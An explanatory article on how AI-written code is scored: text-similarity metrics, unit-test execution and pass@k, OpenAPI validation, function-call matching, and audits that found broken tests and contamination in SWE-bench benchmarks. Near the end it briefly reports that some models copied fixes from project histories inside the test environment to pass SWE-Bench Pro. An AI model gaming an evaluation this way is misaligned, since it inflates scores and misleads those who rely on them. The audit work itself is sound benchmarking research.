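# Scoring AI-Written Code by Running It and Checking It Against a Specification

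## Three ways to score generated code

A benchmark for code-writing language models is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A language model is a program that continues a prompt one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. In a coding benchmark, the prompt describes what a piece of software should do and often includes the opening line of a function. The model's continuation is its answer. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers score them automatically. Some compare the text of the code with a known answer. Most now run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. Others run it and check its behavior against a specification, a machine-readable statement of what a program may or must do, written independently of any one solution.

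The same code can pass under one of these methods and fail under another, so a leaderboard percentage means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

### Comparing the text

Benchmarks usually come with a reference solution for each task, an answer taken to be correct. The crudest text-similarity score is exact match, which gives full marks if the generated code is identical to the reference solution and nothing otherwise. BLEU, a score from machine translation, gives partial credit. For each n, usually from one to four, it computes the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in the generated code that also occur in the reference solution. It then combines those shares into one number and marks down answers that are too short. CodeBLEU extends BLEU by also comparing the two programs' syntax trees and data flow, according to *ProxyWar* (2026), a paper on testing code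 models in game arenas.

Text comparison takes little compute and is safe, because it doesn't run the code. But it can reject correct code that is written differently from the reference. *SPoC* (Kulal et al., 2019), a project on turning pseudocode into programs, gives the example of `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`, which behave the same when `b` is a true-or-false value but fail an exact match. Text comparison can just as easily give a high score to a wrong program. Changing a single `<` to `<=` in a long function may make the program wrong while barely changing its BLEU score.

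### Running the code

Execution-based evaluation scores code by running it against unit tests, regardless of how the code looks. Each test calls the code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. An answer usually counts as correct only if it passes every test for its task.

What matters instead is the quality of the tests. Software testers use the word oracle for whatever decides that a program's behaviour is right: a test, a specification, a proof checker or a person. An oracle can err in two directions, and one small function is enough to show both. Suppose the task is to return the distinct whole numbers in a list, each once, in any order, and a model answers with this Python:

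```python
def distinct(numbers):
    result = []
    for x in numbers:
        if not result or x != result[-1]:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

The code compares each number only with the last one it kept, so it drops repeats that stand side by side and misses all others. Suppose also that the benchmark has a single test:

```python
assert sorted(distinct([1, 1, 2])) == [1, 2]
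```

This is a false pass, which means the oracle accepts wrong code. The input `[1, 2, 1]` would have exposed the mistake, because the function returns all three numbers.

Now suppose that a model answers `return sorted(set(numbers))`, which is right for every list of whole numbers, and that the benchmark has this test instead:

```python
assert distinct([3, 1, 3]) == [3, 1]
```

The function returns `[1, 3]` and fails. The test writer copied the order of the numbers in the reference solution's output, although the task allowed any order. This is a false fail, which means that the oracle rejects correct code. Adding tests helps catch false passes, but each new test can also add a requirement that isn't in the task.

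Real benchmarks contain both weak tests and vague task descriptions. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined a task that asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, a Python data type that does not keep an order, so the result was not guaranteed to be sorted. The function still passed all the tests that came with the task. Liu and colleagues also found task descriptions so vague, for instance about which inputs a function must handle, that a capable model could reasonably interpret them differently from the tests and fail.

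*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formalizes the two errors. Let G be an ideal oracle that is always right, and D the oracle that testers actually have. D is sound if G accepts everything that D accepts, which rules out false passes. D is complete if D accepts everything that G accepts, which rules out false fails. In general, no test oracle can be both sound and complete, and G is unattainable in all but the most trivial cases.

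Part of the reason is that a program does more than return a value. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* retells a 1998 example from the testing specialist Doug Hoffman. If a program adds 2 and 2 and gets 4 but takes ten hours, something has clearly gone wrong. The program might also have deleted a file or sent an email. A test that checks only the returned value would miss all of these problems.

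### Counting attempts: pass@k

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a right program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated answers passes. The simple way to measure it is to generate k answers for each task and count the task as solved if any of them passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, pointed out that this figure can swing widely from one trial to the next, and introduced the estimator that most papers now use. For each task, generate n answers, with n at least as large as k (they used 200), and count the number c that pass. Then

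pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain nothing but failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one pass.

If a task has n = 10 answers and c = 3 of them pass, the estimate for k = 1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers from the ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating 0.30 as the exact chance of success would instead give 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased and gives too low an estimate on average.

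Averaging over tasks can hide how a model's correct answers are distributed among them. If a model generates ten answers per task and exactly three are correct on every task, its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@5 is 0.92. A model that always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven also has a pass@1 of 0.30, but its pass@5 is still 0.30 because more attempts don't solve any more tasks.

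A pass@5 of 0.92 means that a user who asks five times will get at least one passing program in 92% of cases, but somebody still has to pick it out. A user who asks once gets a passing program 30% of the time. The benchmark picks by running its tests. Users often have no tests, which is why Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples when an oracle that knows the unit tests does the picking. One of their models solved 37.7% of tasks with a single answer, and 77.5% with 100 answers per task and the tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, a rough measure of the model's confidence, it solved 44.5%. So about 7 of the 40 points gained were available to someone without the tests. Pass@k is a much fairer guide for a programmer who has good tests.

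A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed, estimated by the average of C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the example above, pass^5 is zero because only three of the ten answers pass. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports both measures for coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Which measure matters depends on whether the user can retry and can recognise success. According to the paper, most researchers run an agent only once per task and report the result as pass@1. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their set-ups ten times, the highest and lowest scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

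### Checking against a specification

Unit tests suit functions that return a value. Much working code matters for what it sends to other machines instead, and a large part of that traffic goes to web APIs, the sets of operations that online services offer to other programs. A program uses a web API by sending a request over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Here is a request to an invented room-booking service:

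```
POST /bookings?notify=true HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Content-Type: application/json

{"room": 12, "date": "2027-03-10"}
```

`POST` is the method, which is the kind of action. GET reads data, POST usually creates it, and DELETE removes it. The host and the path `/bookings` form the URL, or address. The query comes after the question mark and holds short named values. The lines below the first are headers, which carry information about the request, such as the format of its contents. The body follows the blank line and holds the data. A method and a URL together identify an endpoint, which is one operation of the API, so `GET /bookings` and `POST /bookings` are different endpoints.

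Many services publish a specification of their API as an OpenAPI document, which lists the endpoints, their parameters and the data types. The standard format is the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0*. A fragment for the invented service might look like this:

```yaml
paths:
  /rooms:
    get:
      summary: List the rooms that are free on a given day
      parameters:
        - name: date
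          in: query
          required: true
          schema:
            type: string
            format: date
        - name: seats
          in: query
          description: Smallest number of seats the room must have
          schema:
            type: integer
            minimum: 1
```

The `date` parameter is required. The `seats` parameter is optional, because the standard makes query parameters optional unless the document marks them as required. A validator is a program that checks a request against such a document to decide whether the request is legal, meaning that the specification permits it. It does not check whether the request is correct, meaning that it does what the task asked. Suppose the task is to find a room for eight people on 10 March 2027.

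| Request | Legal? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /rooms?date=2027-03-10&seats=8` | Yes | Yes |
| `GET /rooms?date=2027-03-10` | Yes | No: includes rooms that are too small |
| `GET /rooms?date=2027-10-03&seats=8` | Yes | No: wrong day |
| `GET /rooms?seats=8` | No: required date missing | No |
| `GET /rooms?date=2027-03-10&seats=many` | No: not a whole number | No |
| `GET /free-rooms?date=2027-03-10` | No: no such endpoint | No |

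No validator can catch the second and third requests, because the task is not among its inputs. It can check requests against the names, places, types and limits, but it cannot use the English text in `summary` and `description`. It also does not have access to the service's state. The OpenAPI Initiative's tutorial *Parameters and Payload of an Operation* uses a tic-tac-toe API in which a player sets a square by giving a row and a column from 1 to 3 and one of three permitted marks. A validator can reject a move to row 4, but it cannot tell from those parameters whether the square is already taken or whether the move is a good one.

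Judging correctness requires a second oracle, usually a person or an expected request for each task. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz et al., 2025) uses an expected request alongside the OpenAPI document, so it can distinguish a model that invents an endpoint from one that picks a real endpoint that is wrong for the task. The second oracle takes more work, because somebody has to prepare and check an expected request for each new task, while one OpenAPI document covers every endpoint of a service and any number of tasks. The document can also be out of date, in which case a validator will reject calls that work and accept calls that don't.

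### How unit tests became the standard

Researchers first scored generated code by comparing text, largely because they had no tests to run. Kulal and colleagues surveyed five earlier datasets that paired descriptions with code and found that four had no test cases. Work based on such datasets mostly relied on exact match, BLEU and similar scores. Kulal and colleagues built their own dataset from 677 problems on a competitive programming site, which supplied the tests. A system could use some of the tests while it searched for a program, and then had to pass further hidden ones.

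Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, brought the approach to general code-writing models in 2021 with HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to existing exercises were easy to find. They argued that comparing code with a single reference solution cannot account for all the other programs that do the same thing, and they reported evidence that BLEU was a poor guide to whether code worked. They thought that perhaps the most convincing reason to score code with tests was that programmers already judge new code that way.

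By 2025, execution-based scoring had become the de facto standard in papers that present new code models, according to *Evaluating SAP Joule for Code Generation* (2025), an assessment of a commercial coding assistant. Tasks have also grown from single functions to changes in whole software projects. In SWE-Bench Pro, for example, OpenAI says a solution must pass new tests without breaking existing functionality.

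Some benchmarks still use text scores. *RealEmbedBench* (2026), a benchmark for the software inside devices, uses CodeBLEU for code generation and exact match for completing single tokens. It uses pass@1 only for translating programs from one operating system to another, where the code has to compile, run and pass every test.

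## Studies that compare text similarity with execution results

Suppose a task asks for a function that adds two numbers, and the reference solution is `return a + b`. One model wrongly answers `return a - b`, and another correctly answers `return sum((a, b))`. The wrong answer shares three of its four tokens with the reference (`return`, `a` and `b`) and one of its three pairs of neighbouring tokens (`return a`). The right answer shares three of its nine tokens, counting each bracket and the comma, and none of its eight pairs. A BLEU score built from single tokens and pairs multiplies the two fractions and takes the square root, so the wrong answer gets √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.5 and the right answer gets 0. When run on 2 and 3, the wrong answer returns −1 and the right answer returns 5.

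Longer programs have the same problem. *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compares two generated versions of bubble sort with a reference solution. One copies the reference except that a `>` has become `=`, and the code won't run. Its BLEU score is 0.961 out of 1. The other sorts correctly but uses different variable names and stops early once the list is in order. It scores 0.204. CodeBLEU, which gives half its weight to syntax trees and data flow, does little better, with 0.884 for the broken code and 0.265 for the working code.

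### Right and wrong answers get similar scores

Hand-picked examples like these may not be typical, so researchers have scored large sets of answers by both text similarity and execution. In 2021, Chen and colleagues did this with HumanEval answers from Codex, an early OpenAI code model. They computed a BLEU score for every answer and plotted the scores of right and wrong answers separately for four randomly chosen tasks. The two groups overlapped heavily, but the paper doesn't report an error rate for BLEU.

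Most HumanEval tasks need only Python itself. In *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built a dataset, ODEX, from questions that programmers had asked on the website Stack Overflow. It has 945 questions in English, Spanish, Japanese and Russian, with 1,707 tests. Just over half of the questions need at least one library, a package of ready-made code, and the dataset covers 79 libraries. BLEU scores barely differed between answers that passed the tests and answers that failed. Four other text scores, including CodeBLEU, showed a similar pattern.

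Some of the individual cases are extreme:

| What the answer did | BLEU (out of 100) | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled the values in a dictionary with a loop, where the reference used one `update` call | 4.8 | Pass |
| Called `re.match` where the task needed `re.findall` | 92.5 | Fail |
| Copied a secret key but dropped the space at its end | 100 | Fail |
| Wrote out the text `'JKL'` when asked to decode a string into it | 0.6 | Pass |

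The dropped space did not lower the BLEU score because BLEU discards spaces when it splits code into tokens. Wang and colleagues count the last case in favour of execution, since the result is right. But a programmer who wanted to know how to decode such strings would learn nothing from it, so one could equally call it a false pass.

ODEX has fewer than two tests per question on average, so some of its passing answers may be wrong, which would blur any difference between the groups. But this can't fully explain the overlap, because it also appears in a benchmark with far more tests. In *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024) built RepoExec from 355 functions in existing Python projects, with an average of 99 tests each, and again found considerable overlap between the text scores of right and wrong answers. Yet CodeBLEU had a Pearson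 correlation of 0.92 with pass@1. This is very high, since a correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line.

### Ranking models and judging answers

The two findings are compatible, because pass@1 describes a whole set of answers and the overlap concerns single ones. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a text score takes only two values, 80 for code that looks like the reference and 30 for code that doesn't. Among right answers, 60% score 80 and 40% score 30, for an average of 60. Among wrong answers the shares are reversed, and the average is 50. Three models each answer 100 tasks:

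| Model | Right answers | Average text score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 55 |
| C | 80 | 58 |

The text score ranks the models correctly, and its correlation with their pass rates is 1. But of model B's 100 answers, 50 score 80, and 20 of those are wrong. The other 50 score 30, and 20 of those are right. Accepting the high-scoring answers and rejecting the rest would misjudge 40 of the 100, compared with about 50 for a coin toss.

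The averages come out in order because the mistakes occur at the same rate in every model. We can add a model D that also solves 80 tasks but writes in a different style, so its right answers all score 30. If its wrong answers still average 50, its overall average is 34, which puts it last even though it solves as many tasks as C.

On ODEX, BLEU sometimes ranked models in the opposite order from their execution results. On the English questions, a mid-sized model from the CodeGen family solved 35.2% on one attempt and the smallest Codex model solved 31.9%, but the Codex model had a much higher BLEU score, 31.3 against 18.2. The order also flipped within the Codex family. On the Spanish questions, the newest version solved 47.4% and an older one 36.9%, but the older one had the higher BLEU score, 20.4 against 18.5. A correlation of 0.92 on one benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that text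 similarity will rank the next model correctly, especially if that model writes code differently from its predecessors.

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) tested how large a difference in text scores must be to be meaningful, comparing the scores with human grades instead of execution results. Sixteen programmers graded five models' answers to questions from CoNaLa, the collection that also supplied ODEX's English questions. Grades ran from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem), and the researchers converted the averages to a 100-point scale. Codex got 59.9 and the next best model 40.1, but their BLEU scores were nearly identical, at 33.0 and 33.1 respectively.

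Five models make only ten pairs, too few for statistics. Evtikhiev and Sokolov therefore created artificial models by replacing between 1% and 30% of a model's answers with better or worse ones, which brought the total to 81. When two models' BLEU scores differed by two to five points and the difference was statistically significant, BLEU's result differed from the graders' in 15.1% of pairs. The rate was 12.0% for gaps of five to ten points and fell below 1% only for gaps above ten. None of the six text scores in the study reached 95% agreement with the graders when the gap was between two and five points. Researchers had been announcing progress based on much smaller gaps, such as a rise from 29 to 30.

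CodeBLEU did little better overall than BLEU. ChrF, which compares runs of characters instead of tokens, did best of the six. Some scores were more reliable on a second dataset, of code for cards in the game *Hearthstone*, where a two-point gap was enough for ChrF and CodeBLEU to match the graders' judgments. BLEU still disagreed with the graders in about a quarter of pairs with larger gaps.

Human grades differ from test results because the graders could give 3 out of 4 to code that needed a small repair, while such code may fail every test. If anything, this should favour text scores, which also give credit to nearly correct code.

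### Comparing parsed structure

Parsing both pieces of code and comparing their structure is less crude than comparing their text. A parser turns code into a syntax tree, which records which operation takes which inputs and leaves out the layout. `return a + b` and `return (a+b)` have the same tree, but `return sum((a, b))` has a different one, so a strict comparison of trees would still reject it.

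Comparing syntax trees suits code that has few correct forms, such as function calls. In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, a model is given a request and a list of available functions and must write the correct call or calls. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, score many of these calls by their syntax trees. According to *APIGen* (2024), which used the benchmark to test models trained on generated data, the check covers function names, required parameters and data types.

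Suppose a user asks to book a table for four at Luigi's, and the expected call is `book_table(restaurant="Luigi's", guests=4)`. A model that writes `book_table( guests = 4, restaurant = "Luigi's" )` has made the same call, because spaces and the order of named arguments don't matter. If a request needs several independent calls, their order doesn't matter either. But the function's name must match exactly, including capital letters, according to *UniACE* (2026), which restates the leaderboard's rules as instructions for a language model judge. So `Book_Table` fails, as does a call that leaves out the number of guests or passes the text `"four"` instead of a number. A strict match also rejects a call to another function that would have booked the same table, unless the benchmark also accepts that call.

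How strictly to score formatting errors is partly a choice. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) compares calls in a similar way, but when a model's output is not valid JSON, a common data format, the benchmark first uses a prompt to repair it. This separates formatting errors from wrong choices of function, although a real program might crash on the unrepaired output.

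The leaderboard also scores some tasks by execution, which means running the call and comparing the result with the expected one, as *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (2025) describes. The two methods give broadly similar results. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) reports that one IBM model scored 84.1 on tree matching and 86.5 on execution. In *Granite Code Models* (2024), another IBM model beat a version of Code Llama by 22% on tree matching and by 14% on execution. These figures can't show how often the two methods would score the same call differently, because the executable tasks form separate categories, as NVIDIA's guide to running the benchmark, *BFCL Evaluation Type*, shows. Measuring that would require scoring one set of calls both ways.

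*Granite-Function Calling Model* reports that execution scores on tasks using web APIs were brittle, because services were unavailable or limited the number of calls. Tree matching avoids this problem, and Patil and colleagues point out that it scales easily to thousands of functions, but it fits longer tasks less well. The project's page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists later versions with multi-turn conversations, web searches and memory use. In such tasks, many series of calls can reach the same goal, and matching against a single expected series would reject most of them.

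### The case for text matching

The best argument for comparing text is speed. Dong and colleagues timed both methods on APPS-Eval, a set of answers to programming problems with 33,395 examples in its test portion. BLEU took 26 seconds. Running the answers on an average of 181 tests per task took about 20,700 times as long, or roughly six days of computing. With only the original 13 tests per task, it took about 1,500 times as long, or 11 hours. The time depends heavily on the number of tests, and the work can be spread over many machines, but the difference still matters to a developer who wants to check a model every few minutes during training.

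Besides being safe, text comparison always gives the same two texts the same score. Tests can give different results on different days, so Le Hai and colleagues ran each of theirs ten times to filter out the inconsistent ones.

The main advantage of text similarity is that it needs only a reference solution, so it works even when the code can't be run. Code may depend on special hardware, a private database or a library that no longer installs. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) mentions the hardware language Verilog and the old business language COBOL, for which writing thorough tests takes a lot of manual work and automated tools may not exist.

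Evtikhiev and Sokolov add that tests reveal little about weak models. If two models fail every test, both score zero, even if one writes code that a programmer could fix in seconds. In their example, the task is to remove empty values from a dictionary. One answer filters the dictionary but has an extra bracket, and the other lists all the values. Both fail, but the first is much more useful. This limitation mattered more in 2022, since models now pass far more tests, but it still applies to small models and very hard tasks.

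Wang and colleagues make a similar point about the `re.match` answer in ODEX. Its BLEU score of 92.5 is a good sign that one small edit will fix it, but this only helps someone who already knows the answer is wrong, because a correct answer could equally score 92.5. Text scores make more sense as a second measurement after a failed test than as a replacement for the test.

Inspecting the text can also reveal things that tests miss. A model that rewrites an existing function from scratch may pass every test but leave the project with two copies to maintain. Le Hai and colleagues looked at which of the project's own functions and other components each original solution used, and measured what share of them the model's answer also used. One version of Code Llama solved 38.7% of tasks and used 62.3% of these components, while GPT-4o-mini solved only 30.3% but used 74.8%.

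### Predicting test results with a trained model

Dong and colleagues propose CodeScore, a newer method designed to predict execution results while keeping the speed of text comparison. They started with a language model already trained on code and trained it further on 267,162 generated answers, each labelled with the share of tests it had passed. Given a new answer and the task description, a reference solution or both, the model predicts that share without running the code. On APPS-Eval, scoring with CodeScore took up to 44 times as long as with BLEU, or about 19 minutes.

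The table shows the Spearman correlation between how each score ranks individual answers and how they rank by the share of tests passed. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The score in the last row comes from running the code on a small set of tests, while the reference ranking uses 100 or more.

| Score | APPS-Eval | MBPP-Eval | HE-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
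| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| CodeScore, with description and reference | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Running a small set of tests | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

CodeScore is clearly better than BLEU and CodeBLEU. It had no extra training for HE-Eval, which is based on HumanEval, so some of what it learned carries over to other tasks. On APPS-Eval, it also beats running a small number of tests. But only about one in 900 answers in the APPS-Eval test set passed every test, so CodeScore's 0.70 there mostly reflects how well it separates bad answers from worse ones. On the other two datasets, where more answers were right, running a few tests did better than CodeScore.

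Dong and colleagues also asked ten doctoral students to rate, from 0 to 5, how reasonable the scores for 100 answers looked. CodeBLEU got 2.1, CodeScore got 3.4, and the true share of tests passed got 4.6.

MATCH, from Ghoummaid and colleagues at Bosch, scores code without a reference solution. It turns the task description and the code into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. It is trained to make the vectors more similar when the code is right for the task and less similar when it is wrong. On HumanEval answers in Java, Python, JavaScript and C++, its Spearman correlation with the test results was between 0.63 and 0.70, compared with 0.22 to 0.33 for BLEU and 0.31 to 0.50 for ICE-Score, which asks a language model to grade the code. Ghoummaid and colleagues ran ICE-Score with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may well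 be better judges.

MATCH reached only 0.52 on MBPP-Eval, a level at which many wrong answers still rank above right ones. In the same comparison, CodeScore got 0.49 when given the task description but no reference solution. Dong and colleagues had reported 0.57 for CodeScore with that input, so it isn't clear that MATCH is ahead.

Both methods also depend on execution for training, because their labels come from running thousands of answers. MATCH's HumanEval results come from models trained on one part of that dataset and tested on another, and Ghoummaid and colleagues say its performance on entirely new kinds of tasks is uncertain. They also note that MATCH tends to give high scores to code with minor typos. They consider this useful for developers sketching a program, but for production code they recommend adding unit tests or a check that the code compiles.

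## Audits of unit-test benchmarks

Comparing text scores with test results only makes sense if the tests are right. Since 2024, engineers and AI agents have reviewed the tasks and tests of the most widely reported coding benchmarks and found many tests that reject correct code and others that accept wrong code. Most of this work concerns SWE-bench and two benchmarks that grew out of it, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

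### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. The model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and it answers with a patch, a set of changes to the code. The reference solution, or reference patch, is the fix that the project's developers adopted. They submitted it with tests in a pull request, a proposal to change the project.

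OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests used to grade a model's patch. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The model doesn't see any of these tests, and its patch must pass all of them to count as solving the task.

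The developers wrote the tests to confirm their own fix, sometimes after a discussion that the model can't see. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is about a function that ignores its `copy` option. The developers decided to phase the option out. Their test requires a warning with an exact two-sentence message, so a model that makes the option work instead will fail.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI dropped 68.3% overall, which it admits was probably more than necessary. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores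 also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase was not only due to removing hard tasks.

### Faults that survived the screening

By early 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Tests in 35.5% of the audited tasks were too strict and required particular implementation details, while tests in 18.8% checked for functionality that the description never mentioned. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

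A task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, shows how a strict test can reject a good fix. The issue concerns pyreverse, a part of pylint that draws diagrams of classes. A user complains that it ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that give a variable's type. For a class with the parameter `a: str = None`, the user would like the diagram to show `a : String`. The developers' fix includes a new function called `get_annotation`, and one of their test files imports it by name:

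```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`, so a model might fix the diagrams but name its function `read_type_hint`, or add the code to an existing function. Python then raises an error when the test file tries to import `get_annotation`, and none of the tests in the file run. The task counts as failed even though the diagrams are right.

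A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has the other common fault. The developers used a single pull request to fix three separate issues in one function. Their tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. A test that rejects correct code will make a model fail, so faulty tasks were bound to be overrepresented in this group. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark, and the true rate is higher if any of the 362 unreviewed tasks are also faulty.

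### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced the benchmark as a harder successor with better protection against contamination. The best models at the time solved 23% of it, compared with over 70% of SWE-bench Verified. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks in several programming languages. Each task comes with written requirements and a description of the interface, so models should not have to guess a name like `get_annotation`.

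OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reported a second audit. Top scores on the public tasks had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For the audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither count includes faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed over. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

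If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task scores 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least 10.3 points from broken tasks, or about 75 of the 731. The minimum depends on which estimate is right:

| Share of tasks broken | Highest score from sound tasks alone | Points that must come from broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (agents and researcher) | 72.6% | 7.7 |
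| 30% (OpenAI's overall estimate) | 70.0% | 10.3 |
| 34.1% (engineers) | 65.9% | 14.4 |

These figures assume that the model makes no mistakes on sound tasks. If it solves 90% of them, those tasks contribute 63 points, and the other 17.3 must come from broken tasks.

This is possible because models can still pass some broken tasks. Some are too easy because their tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch passes. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers 9.4%. Models can also guess what a strict test requires, especially when most programmers would choose the same name or message. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, identified four tasks in SWE-bench Verified that nearly all the top agents pass even though the tests require an unstated detail, such as an exact error message.

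Models can also obtain a fix without working it out themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the project histories inside the test environment. Other models may remember fixes from their training.

### Remembered answers

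Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, is hard to avoid when the tasks come from popular public projects. In its February audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task in SWE-bench Verified, trying different prompts over 15 turns. All three reproduced a reference patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of one Django task, reproduced the developers' change to the rule for valid usernames, which replaces a `$` with `\Z` in two places, along with the correct line numbers. The model had no description of the bug, so it can't have deduced this. OpenAI published selected examples and did not say how many tasks each model could recall.

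Memory is especially useful on tasks with faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model noted that such a parameter may have been added around Django 4.1. An equally capable model that hadn't been trained on later versions of Django would have had to guess the name.

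Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common such recall is. They revealed each issue in SWE-bench Verified to a model piece by piece, without giving it access to the code, and human experts checked its answers for details it hadn't been told. Every model they tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that earlier work had found models could name the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with up to 53% of tasks from other projects.

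A model that knows an answer may still be able to solve the task without it, so they then disguised the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Scores for three models fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but they tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issues made little difference.

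Unfamiliar names might simply make code harder to work with. A check for this used 110 tasks published after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but 17.27% is only 19 tasks, and the check covered just one model.

The effect on scores may also be shrinking. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed tasks if the model seemed to have trained on the project and the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. This lowered the ten leading entries' solve rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% in relative terms. But the drop shrank from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models. Newer models may therefore have memorized many of the answers but not often need them to solve the tasks.

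SWE-Bench Pro seems to have less of this problem. OpenAI found some contamination in it, but no model could produce a complete reference patch word for word. Some developers now screen for contamination themselves. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic excluded tasks with signs of memorization from its main results when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

### Wrong patches that pass

Weak tests and contamination make scores too high, while overly strict tests make them too low. Researchers have measured the effect of weak tests by adding more tests. Liu and colleagues did this for HumanEval in 2023 with EvalPlus, a system that generates new inputs with a language model and by altering existing inputs. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as the original and caught a significant amount of wrong code that had passed before. A version with 1/47 as many tests as HumanEval+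 worked almost as well, so most of the new tests were redundant.

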